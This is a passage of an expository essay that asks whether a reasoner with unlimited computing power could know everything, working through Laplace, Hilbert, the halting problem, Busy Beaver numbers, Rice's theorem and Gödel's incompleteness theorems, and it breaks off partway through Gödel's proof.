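# Would unlimited computing power yield unlimited knowledge? The argument and Gödel's incompleteness theorems

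## The argument from unlimited computing power to unlimited knowledge

A superintelligence is a reasoner far better than humans at cognitive work. One line of thought about such a reasoner holds that all knowledge comes out of computation, so that a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could know everything. The usual reply cites two results of the 1930s: the incompleteness theorems of the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel, about what follows from a fixed set of axioms, and the halting problem of the English mathematician Alan Turing, about what a computer can decide. Both are relevant, but people also cite them to dismiss machine intelligence altogether, which neither supports. It helps to have the argument in pieces first:

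1. The reasoner can run any computation to its end.
2. Every truth is the output of some computation that the reasoner can find and trust.
3. The reasoner has the inputs that this computation needs.

Therefore the reasoner can know every truth.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Suppose the reasoner wants to know whether 2,147,483,647 is prime. It can divide by every whole number from 2 to 46,340, the largest it needs to check. None divides the number evenly, so it is prime. The only input is the number itself. But to know whether it will rain in Lisbon next Tuesday, the reasoner needs a weather model and many measurements, and here the argument depends on premise 3.

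### Who holds it

Hardly anyone defends the argument explicitly, and critics spell it out more often than defenders do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) report that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power to be "practically unbounded", but they name no one who says so outright. They give some grounds for the assumption before rejecting it: humans are probably not near the maximum possible intelligence, AI systems already beat them at some tasks, and the world may be regular enough for a good enough reasoner to predict. Only the point about prediction comes close to supporting omniscience. The others show at most that an AI could be far more intelligent than humans, and a commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objected to mixing that claim with the claim of omniscience. An AI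 that imitated ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would be far more capable than humans but still would not know everything.

The bluntest statement of a link between unlimited computing power and unlimited knowledge comes from an opponent, James La Forte. His blog post *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible* argues that a machine that never needed experiments would need infinite knowledge, that infinite knowledge requires infinite computing power, and that superintelligence is therefore impossible. This makes unlimited computing power necessary for unlimited knowledge, whereas the argument above needs it to be sufficient, given the inputs.

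Adam Olszewski (2024) is a more careful critic. In *The Limits of Computer Science*, he describes the unstated goal of computing as an artificial "god" whose qualities include omniscience, and he examines an argument by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that seems to remove any limit on what machines can imitate. Weizsäcker asks anyone who claims that no machine can simulate some action to describe that action. A clear description, he argues, will serve as instructions for building the machine, while an unclear one fails to say what the action is. Olszewski objects that a clear description may not provide instructions. Drawing on the logician Alonzo Church, he distinguishes specifying which answer belongs to each question from giving a procedure for finding the answers. For example, "Name the winning ticket before the lottery is drawn" is a clear description, but nobody can build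 a machine from it.

The physicist Frank Tipler comes closest to defending this argument. In his Omega Point theory, the universe eventually collapses, with life controlling all its matter and energy and computing ever faster as the end approaches. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, argued that because the stored information becomes infinite at the last moment, "it is reasonable to say that the Omega Point is omniscient". John Leslie, reviewing Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* for the London Review of Books, described the idea as "a person knowing infinitely much".

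But infinite knowledge need not include everything, just as an infinite list of all the even numbers contains no odd ones. Tipler also uses "omniscient" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. His Omega Point knows whatever it is possible to know about the physical universe, and how much can be known is the question in dispute. The philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, quotes Tipler as calling the theory viable but not believing in it. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes the collapse that his theory requires unlikely.

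### Laplace and Hilbert

The idea behind the argument is much older than computers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and was "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". Such an intelligence would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace distinguished the data (premise 3) from the capacity to analyze them (premise 1), which modern versions of the argument often fail to do. His determinism gave him a restricted form of premise 2. If each state of the universe is the effect of the one before it and the cause of the one after it, then a correct calculation from the present must give the future, at least for physical events.

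Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted its return for the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then laboriously calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the Sun in early April 1759. The comet reached that point a few weeks earlier, and Laplace counted the prediction as a success. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described, which is why people need probability. Heninger and Johnson answer him with chaos, in which tiny errors of measurement grow into large errors of prediction. The physicist David Wolpert's reply is a proof about predictors that are part of the universe they predict.

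In mathematics, the corresponding optimist was David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the early twentieth century. He was answering the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who told a society of German scientists and physicians in 1872 that certain problems, such as the nature of matter and force, would never be solved. Du Bois-Reymond's slogan was *ignorabimus*, "we shall never know". *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, by James T. Smith, traces Hilbert's reply over three decades. In 1900 Hilbert declared that every definite mathematical problem must have an exact settlement, but admitted that nobody had proved this. On 8 September 1930 he went further, telling the same society that there was no *ignorabimus* in mathematics, nor in his opinion in natural science, and declaring, "We must know, We will know." The day before, at a round table in the same city, the 24-year-old Gödel had announced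 his first incompleteness theorem.

Hilbert's claim was more guarded than the slogan. He counted a problem as settled if someone proved it impossible to solve. By that standard, Ferdinand von Lindemann settled the ancient problem of squaring the circle in 1882 by showing that it cannot be done with ruler and compass. Hilbert also required that a solution take a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses, in a passage Craig DeLancey quotes in *Hilbert's Challenge*. Hilbert was talking about people and pure reason, but this requirement connects his claim to machines. If every problem has a solution in finitely many checkable steps, a machine with enough time can find it by trying every possible sequence of steps. If Hilbert was right, premise 2 would then hold for the whole of mathematics, provided that a program could also generate the hypotheses to start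 from.

### Every truth, or always more

"Unlimited knowledge" can mean knowing every truth, or it can mean knowledge that grows without end. Knowledge can grow without end and still leave out some truths, just as someone who lists the even numbers never runs out but never reaches 7. Arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on), and a reasoner that works step by step has reached only finitely many of them at any moment. So the argument can show at most that such a reasoner could eventually reach any given truth, though it would never have reached them all.

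The physicist David Deutsch defends the thesis that knowledge can grow without end, which is much harder to refute. Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, holds that the laws of physics set no limit on what people can eventually understand. In a passage that The Marginalian (2011) reprinted, he asks whether progress must end, in catastrophe or in some kind of completion, and answers that it is unbounded. He told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that he did not believe in a final theory of physics, since deeper theories would always reveal deeper problems. On this view, unbounded progress is close to the opposite of the omniscience in the argument's conclusion, because no reasoner ever reaches a state of knowing everything.

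Deutsch does not think that computing power produces knowledge by itself either. *The Fabric of Reality* (Deutsch, 1997) adopts the cosmology of the Omega Point but objects to Tipler's "exaggerated claims". Infinitely many computational steps are available in that cosmology, yet Deutsch still describes intelligent beings creating knowledge by criticising their ideas until the end.

Deutsch's case against limits is largely about the burden of proof. In a 2023 interview with Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, he granted that we cannot know there is no wall somewhere in the universe of ideas. But he said that positing a wall without an explanation is like announcing that the world will end on a Tuesday, with no reason why it shouldn't be Wednesday. This is a good reply to a vague feeling that some things must lie beyond us, but not to Gödel or Turing, who proved their limits. It hardly needs to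 answer them, because their limits concern whether a reasoner can reach every truth, and knowledge can grow endlessly even if some truths stay out of reach. Deutsch comes closer to the strong reading when he tells Horgan that nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery, though that claim depends heavily on what counts as worth understanding.

### Programs and proofs

The premises speak of computation, and the replies to them speak of proof, so both need exact meanings.

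A program is a finite list of exact instructions, such as "divide *n* by every number from 2 to *n* − 1, and report 'prime' if none goes in evenly". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed program with unbounded memory. It moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. For example, a very small machine can add one to a number written as a row of 1s by moving right along the row and writing another 1 in the first blank square. A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person could follow by rote. In the Scientific American post *Will Computers Ever Know Everything?*, Michael Moyer reports the view of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges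 that defining what is computable was Turing's greatest contribution, ahead of his wartime codebreaking.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by the rules, and a program can check whether a list is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the natural numbers, includes the axioms *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*), where S means "the next number after". In this notation, 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, so 1 + 1 = 2 is written S0 + S0 = SS0. To prove it, we use the second axiom to get S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), then the first axiom to replace S0 + 0 with S0, which gives SS0.

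Three properties of such systems matter throughout:

- A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. One that proved both 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 ≠ 2 would be inconsistent.
- A system is sound if it proves only true statements. A toy system with the single axiom "7 is even" and no rules never contradicts itself, so it is consistent, but it is not sound.
- A system is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a suitable set of axioms for whole numbers with addition, but without multiplication, is complete.

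### What "unlimited" and "computable" have to mean

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "unlimited computing power" means. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a convenient test case because a program can check any one even number (10 = 3 + 7), but there is always another to check.

| Reading of "unlimited" | What the reasoner gets | Checking Goldbach's conjecture number by number |
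|---|---|---|
| Very large but finite | A fixed budget, however huge | Stops somewhere; a clean record so far settles nothing |
| Unbounded but finite | As much time and memory as it wants, but finitely many steps before any answer | Finds a counterexample if there is one; otherwise runs for ever |
| Infinitely many steps completed | An endless computation that nevertheless finishes | Tests every even number, then reports |
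| Oracle | An imagined device that answers questions no program can decide | Gives the verdict without any checking |

"Unlimited computing power" will mean unbounded but finite computing power unless otherwise stated. This is the natural idealisation of an ordinary computer, and it matches Hilbert's demand for finite solutions. Tipler's Omega Point instead involves a completed infinity of steps. The table also shows why proof is valuable to a finite reasoner. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would cover all the even numbers in finitely many lines, so a machine could read it and stop.

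The slogan that all knowledge is computable is just as ambiguous. In one sense, it means that computers can store all knowledge as data. Frédéric Prost (2020), in *The Epistemic Landscape*, points out that anyone can encode a book, a picture or a recorded lecture as a string of 0s and 1s, so a computer can store all the knowledge people can pass on to one another. This is true, but it doesn't support the argument, because computers can store falsehoods just as well. A disk containing every possible page of text would include both the right and the wrong answers to every question.

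The slogan can also mean that computers can check knowledge once somebody supplies it, as programs such as Isabelle and Coq do for mathematical proofs. Checking is far more useful than storage, but somebody still has to come up with what they check. Prost considers the obvious remedy, a machine that prints all proofs one after another. This machine eventually reaches every statement that is provable in its system. But it reaches every truth in the system's language only if all those truths are provable there, and the reasoner can rely on what it prints only if the system is sound.

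The argument requires a stronger sense, in which a program can produce the knowledge by starting from the question and any relevant data and stopping with the right answer. Even this is too easy to satisfy if questions are taken one at a time. For any yes-or-no question, one trivial program prints "yes" and another prints "no". One of them is correct, but that doesn't tell anyone which. Premise 2 is therefore that the reasoner can find the right program and trust it. The serious version of the claim is about whole families of questions, with a single program that answers every question in the family correctly.

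The halting problem challenges premise 2 on this point for families of questions. It also shows that premise 1 applies only to computations that eventually stop. Gödel's theorems challenge premise 2's assumption that some trustworthy system will supply a proof of each truth. People have tried to defend the premise by letting the reasoner adopt new axioms, by crediting human mathematicians with an insight that no program has, and by accepting well-founded guesses in place of proofs. Speculation about exotic physics concerns premise 1, since a machine that completed infinitely many steps would satisfy a stronger form of it.

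Chaos is a problem for premise 3, and so is the simpler need to observe the world. Laplace did not specify where his intelligence was located, but a reasoner inside the universe has to count itself among the things it is trying to know, which makes both premises 2 and 3 harder to defend. The machines that engineers can actually build do not satisfy premise 1.

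## What unlimited time and memory settle, and what the halting problem rules out

The argument gets a lot right. With unlimited time and memory, a reasoner could find every theorem of any formal system without any mathematical talent. Suppose Peano arithmetic is written with 20 symbols, including one that marks the end of a line. There are 20 strings of one symbol, 400 of two, 8,000 of three, and so on. The reasoner writes out all the strings of one length, checks which are proofs, and moves on to the next length. It finishes every length because each has finitely many strings and every check is mechanical. Every proof is a finite string, so the reasoner eventually finds it. It would find a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 early on. If it did the same with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of mathematics, it would eventually find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

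In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a computer can always solve this by trying every string. With strings of 0s and 1s and *n* = 1,000, there are 2^1000 strings to try, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a real computer finished. Gödel remarked that a machine that solved this problem quickly could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. They would pick an *n* so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be "no reason to think further about the problem". The reasoner in the argument has such a machine, but a failed search up to *n* symbols does not rule out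 a longer proof.

Chess is a finite problem too, because a game is drawn once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The reasoner can solve it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is. Then it marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Programmers have done this for all chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team combined the method with a search forward from the opening to show that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody knows the result for chess, but an unlimited reasoner could work it out. It could also break any cipher with a finite key, provided it could recognise the right message.

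The reasoner can also settle some questions about infinitely many cases. Presburger's axioms for whole numbers with addition are complete, so for any statement in their language, the reasoner can list proofs until either the statement or its negation turns up. One such statement is that every number from 8 onwards is a sum of 3s and 5s (8 = 3 + 5, 9 = 3 + 3 + 3, 10 = 5 + 5). The search for a proof ends, although checking the numbers one at a time never would. A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable when one program answers all of them correctly, as this search does for the questions in Presburger's language.

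In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a procedure that does the same for the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication. It removes phrases such as "there is an *x*" one at a time. For example, "there is an *x* with *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" means the same as "*b*² − 4*c* is at least 0", which no longer mentions *x*. Once all such phrases are gone, only arithmetic and comparisons remain, which a computer can check. Since coordinates turn points and lines into numbers and equations, the procedure also settles much of school geometry. *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (Jutla and Sharma, 2026) describes another decidable theory, whose statements can refer to sets of whole numbers but cannot use addition. Its decision procedure is far too slow for real computers, but a reasoner with unlimited time could run it.

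The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because Tarski's language cannot single out the whole numbers. It therefore cannot express the hard questions about whole numbers, which arise when they come with both addition and multiplication, as in Peano arithmetic.

### Searching for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture is one of these questions. A program can test it by taking each even number from 4 onwards and trying every pair of smaller numbers that add up to it. If both numbers in some pair are prime, the program moves on (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). If no pair works, it prints the even number and stops.

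If the conjecture is true, the program runs for ever and never prints "true". Even after a trillion years, an observer couldn't tell whether the conjecture was true or the program had not yet reached the first counterexample, so waiting alone can never confirm the conjecture.

This program can be very small. A Turing machine's instructions are grouped into states, with one instruction in each state for every symbol the machine might read. Scott Aaronson reported in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that his student Adam Yedidia had built a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states. Leng (2024) used the proof-checking program Lean to verify a machine with 27 states, and then reduced it to 25. With two symbols, the 25-state machine has 50 short instructions, and mathematicians have failed since 1742 to answer the question of whether it ever halts.

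The largest search so far covers every even number up to 4 × 10^18, a record that *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats as the benchmark. But a conjecture can pass a long search and still be false. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any number greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). This first fails at 906,150,257.

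Goldbach's conjecture was still unproved in September 2026. That month the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers being added need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) claims to prove the original, but this remains unverified.

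A proof can establish that a Turing machine will never halt, even though no amount of waiting could. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of primes, is an example. Programmers had encoded it in a 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, published a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The proof takes 17 million lines of Lean code, but it is finite, and it establishes that the machine will run for ever.

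Questions of the form "does this rule have a counterexample?" are semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no". Questions of the form "does this formal system prove this statement?" are also semi-decidable, since the reasoner can list proofs until it finds one for the statement. If a second program could confirm every "no" for such a family of questions, the family would be decidable, because the reasoner could alternate between the two programs, one step each, and one of them would always stop.

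The reasoner can use the same trick on Goldbach's conjecture by alternating between a search for a counterexample and a search for a proof in ZFC. If ZFC is sound, whichever search succeeds gives the right answer. The two searches would run forever only if the conjecture were true but unprovable in ZFC, which nobody has ruled out.

### The halting problem

A better method would be a program that could examine the Goldbach search and work out whether it ever stops, without having to wait. This program would settle Goldbach's conjecture at once, and every other question that a search for counterexamples can express. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing's 1936 paper contains the essential proof that no program can do this, although his own version concerned machines that are meant to print digits for ever. In its modern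 form, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input, H always stops, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
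3. D is a program, so it has a text of its own. Run D on that text.
4. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops, so H was wrong again.
5. H was supposed to be right about every program, so H cannot exist.

Running a program on its own text is legitimate. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

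A crude attempt at H shows why more power does not help. Suppose H runs a program for a billion steps and outputs "runs for ever" if it has not stopped by then. D, run on its own text, begins by running H, which takes at least a billion steps. So when H simulates D for a billion steps, D has not stopped, and H outputs "runs for ever". D then stops. Raising the limit to a trillion steps would make H right about this D, but the new H would be wrong, in the same way, about a new D built from it.

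The proof assumes only that H is a program that always finishes, however many steps it takes and however much memory it uses. A faster computer runs both H and D faster, but D still does the opposite of whatever H predicts. The proof also holds however clever H's design is, even if H designed itself. It would fail only if H were something other than a program, such as an oracle, because then D would not be an ordinary program either.

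Limiting memory makes the halting problem decidable. A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input can be in only finitely many configurations. With 100 bits of memory and nothing else to keep track of, it has at most 2^100. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier configuration, and since the same configuration always leads to the same next step, it will repeat the same steps forever. An unlimited reasoner could therefore decide whether any program stops on any such computer ever built. The general halting problem is undecidable because it also covers programs whose memory use grows without limit.

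The result also ended Hilbert's hope, from the 1920s, that a mechanical procedure might determine whether any mathematical statement is true. A weaker hope was that a procedure might at least determine whether a given formal system proves a statement, refutes it or does neither. Aaronson explains that the work of Turing and Alonzo Church ruled this out too. If a program stops, a record of its steps can serve as a proof in Peano arithmetic that it stops. If Peano arithmetic is sound, it has no such proof for a program that never stops. So a procedure that could tell which statements Peano arithmetic proves could also tell which programs stop.

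This also answers Gödel's remark about choosing a large enough *n*. If a program could calculate, for every statement, a length within which a proof must appear if there is one, the reasoner could search up to that length and, if no proof appeared, conclude that none exists. This would sort provable statements from unprovable ones, which no program can do, so no program can calculate such a length for every statement.

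### More functions than programs

A counting argument reaches a similar conclusion without any program that runs on its own text. A program is a finite piece of text, so all programs fit on a single list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Strike out all of them except those that answer "yes" or "no" for every natural number. Each remaining program is a row in an endless table, which might begin like this:

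| Question the program answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it even? | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| Is it prime? | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Is it less than 3? | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Is it greater than 2? | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Function made by reversing the diagonal | no | yes | no | no |

The last line takes the answers on the diagonal and reverses them. The resulting function differs from the first program at 0, from the second at 1, and so on down the list. Since the list contains every program that could compute the function, no program does. Georg Cantor used this method in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. Here it shows that yes-or-no functions on the natural numbers outnumber programs, so most of these functions have no program that computes them.

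This objection to unlimited knowledge is weaker than it sounds. English sentences are also finite pieces of text, so they can be listed too, and most of these functions have no description in English or any other language. Nobody could ask a question about a particular one of them. The halting problem is a more serious obstacle because anyone can state it, and programmers often want to know the answer.

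### Single questions and infinite families

The halting problem is an infinite family of questions, one for each program and input. No single yes-or-no question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, is undecidable in Turing's sense, though people often describe hard questions that way. Either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. The same is true of any finite number of questions. For the first million programs on a list, there is a correct table of a million answers, and a short program can look them up, but the difficulty is knowing which table is correct.

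Every halting question has a program that answers it, but a defender of the argument cannot assume that the reasoner could find the right program for each one. The reasoner itself runs on a program. If it could find and run the right program for every halting question, the whole process would be a single program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

We can even construct a question on which a given reasoner fails. Suppose the reasoner runs a fixed program R that never gives a wrong answer about whether a program stops, but sometimes searches for ever without answering. We build D from R as before and ask R whether D stops on its own text. If R answered "stops", D would loop, and if R answered "runs for ever", D would stop. Either answer would be wrong, so R gives none, and D waits for ever for R's answer. "D never stops on its own text" is therefore a true statement that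 R will never output, however long it runs.

So premise 2 is false for any reasoner that runs on a fixed program and never makes mistakes. The missing truth is specific to R, though. Another reasoner could answer this question about D correctly and fail on a different one. The proof doesn't identify a question that no reasoner could answer. It also doesn't exempt people, unless they can do something that no program can.

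### Busy Beavers

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute. It is defined using all the Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine takes. Each *n* has only finitely many machines, so BB(*n*) is a definite whole number.

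Anyone who knew these values could solve the halting problem for blank tapes. To find out whether a 25-state machine halts, they would run it for BB(25) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop, since no 25-state machine that halts takes longer. Running the 25-state Goldbach machine for that many steps would settle the conjecture. But deciding which machines halt on a blank tape is as impossible as the general problem, because a machine can begin by writing any input on its tape. So no program computes BB(*n*) for every *n*.

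An upper bound on BB(*n*) would be as useful as the exact value, since running a machine longer than necessary doesn't change whether it halts. So no program can compute an upper bound for every *n* either. BB(*n*) therefore eventually overtakes any function a program can compute, including *n*! and towers of exponents such as 2^(2^(2^*n*)).

People can still work out individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, although in 1963 Radó had called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present". In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum for five states. In 2024 an online collaboration, whose contributors mostly had no academic post, proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues,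 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

Every five-state machine that halts does so soon enough to simulate, so the hard part was proving that the others never stop. A five-state machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction either halts the machine or specifies one of 2 symbols to write, one of 2 directions to move and one of 5 states to enter, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 + 1 = 21 possibilities. There are therefore 21^10, or about 17 trillion, machines. The collaboration reduced this to 181,385,789 by skipping machines that differ only in irrelevant ways.

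They then wrote programs that each decided whether the machines in a large class halt. Most of these programs searched for a set of configurations that included the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine could never leave by following its rules. In a simpler case, the same kind of reasoning shows that a program that starts at 0, repeatedly adds 2 and stops only if it reaches an odd number will never stop, because adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number.

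All these methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before settling into an endless loop. The proof-checking program Coq verified the whole proof, which covers far too many machines to check by hand. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter on this research, reports that contributors finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, with Claude doing much of the work.

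For six states, only lower bounds are known. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a contributor who goes by mxdys set two records within nine days in June 2025. The second still stood in the autumn of 2026, when BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gave the bound as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of exponents, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). If *X* is the value of a tower of slightly more than eight 10s, and *Y* is the value of a tower of *X* 10s, then BB(6) is greater than a tower of *Y* 10s.

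The exact value may remain unknown for a long time, because it depends on machines such as Antihydra. In effect, this six-state machine starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers so far. If odd and even come up about as randomly as heads and tails, the machine will almost certainly never halt, but nobody has proved that it won't.

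Even so, the number of unsolved six-state machines is falling quickly, from 1,064 in late July 2026 to 608 on 30 October, counting equivalent machines as one. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to the growing use of AI solvers. The halting theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine, but it doesn't limit how many machines people can settle one by one. Anyone whose proofs all come from one fixed set of axioms will also be unable to settle some machines. Even ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(748).

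### Rice's theorem and checking programs

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that many other questions about programs are undecidable, as halting is. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

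Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "hello". We could then find out whether a program P stops on some input by writing a new program that runs P on that input, ignores anything P prints, and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any property that Rice's theorem covers, with "print 'hello'" replaced by another suitable behaviour. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text or running time. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or stops within 1,000 steps.

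The theorem rules out a checker that takes any program and always gives the right verdict on its behaviour. Some people conclude from this that no AI could ever verify that another AI is safe, but verification rarely requires such a checker. Someone who wants to use a particular program needs to know about that program, and people can often prove what they need. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues used the proof-checking program Isabelle to prove that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The five-state Busy Beaver proof settled the behaviour of more than 181 million programs, even though, as Blanchard and colleagues note, no universal method exists.

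A checker can also avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by leaving some cases undecided. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, but first runs a checker that rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. The checker rejects some harmless programs, which developers then have to rewrite in a form it can verify. An AI that checked other AIs could likewise approve only systems that came with a proof of safety. Rice's theorem would limit which systems it could approve, but would not make its approvals unreliable.

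The theorem doesn't prevent an unlimited reasoner from checking many AI systems. A neural network with fixed settings that reads at most a fixed number of symbols and produces one output in a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible inputs, so an unlimited reasoner could try them all and check each output against any exact rule. Real checkers can't do this because there are far too many inputs. They also need somebody to write the rule, and nobody has yet said exactly what counts as safe behaviour for an AI that acts in the world.

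## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems prove

A reasoner that lists every proof in a formal system eventually finds everything the system proves. So if some formal system proved every mathematical truth and nothing false, premise 2 would hold for all of mathematics. Gödel showed in 1931 that no such system exists, even for statements about the natural numbers alone.

In its modern form, his first incompleteness theorem covers every formal system that meets three conditions:

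1. A program can list the system's axioms.
2. The system can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.
3. The system is consistent.

Any such system is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement the system neither proves nor refutes. Logicians call such a statement independent of the system. The second theorem, which requires the system to include slightly more arithmetic, is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

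The second condition requires very little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic meets it with seven axioms. It lacks induction, the principle in Peano arithmetic that every number has a property if 0 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Set theory also meets the condition, although its axioms don't mention numbers, because mathematicians can translate arithmetic into statements about sets.

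If any one of the conditions is dropped, a complete system is possible. Taking every true statement about the natural numbers as an axiom would give a complete and consistent system, but no program could list the axioms. Presburger's system for addition is complete because it lacks multiplication. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves everything. If it proves both A and not-A, then A implies "A or 1 = 2", and together with not-A, that implies 1 = 2.

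The theorems have little bearing on most other subjects because those subjects don't meet the conditions. *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* (Luminet, 2008) mentions that the French intellectual Régis Debray applied them to politics, which has no axioms for a program to list.

### From the halting problem to the first theorem

The halting problem gives a short proof of most of the first theorem. Let F be a system that meets the three conditions. If a program stops, F can prove that it stops, since even Robinson arithmetic can check a record of the program's steps. Suppose F could also prove "this program never stops" for every program that never stops.

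We could then find out whether any program P stops by alternating between running P and listing F's proofs until P stops or we find a proof that it never stops. We could trust that proof, because if P did stop, F would prove that too, which would make F inconsistent. But no program can solve the halting problem, so some program never stops even though F cannot prove it.

This proof doesn't identify such a program, but we can build one. Let M be a program that lists F's proofs and stops if it finds a proof of "M never stops". M can check for statements about itself because a program can include instructions for reconstructing its own text. If F proved "M never stops", M would find the proof and stop. F would then also prove "M stops", but a consistent system can't prove both. So F has no such proof, and M never stops. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* calls the fact that M does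 not stop "true and unprovable".

"M never stops" is a Π₁ sentence, meaning a statement that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. Here, a number *n* has the property if M is still running after *n* steps. Goldbach's conjecture is another Π₁ sentence.

### Gödel's own proof

Gödel proved his theorem five years before Turing's paper, so he could not use programs. Instead he gave each formula a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about formulas. For example, let 0 have the code 1 and = have the code 3. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 3, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes gives 2^1 × 3^3 × 5^1 = 270. Factoring 270 recovers the formula.

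A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. "Number *x* is the code of a proof of formula number *y*" is a statement of arithmetic, just as "*x* is divisible by *y*" is. Gödel could now construct a sentence about its own provability:

1. Write a formula with a blank for a number: "F does not prove the result of filling the blank in formula number ___ with that same number."
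2. Work out the code of this formula. Call it *q*.
3. Fill the blank with *q*, and call the resulting sentence G.

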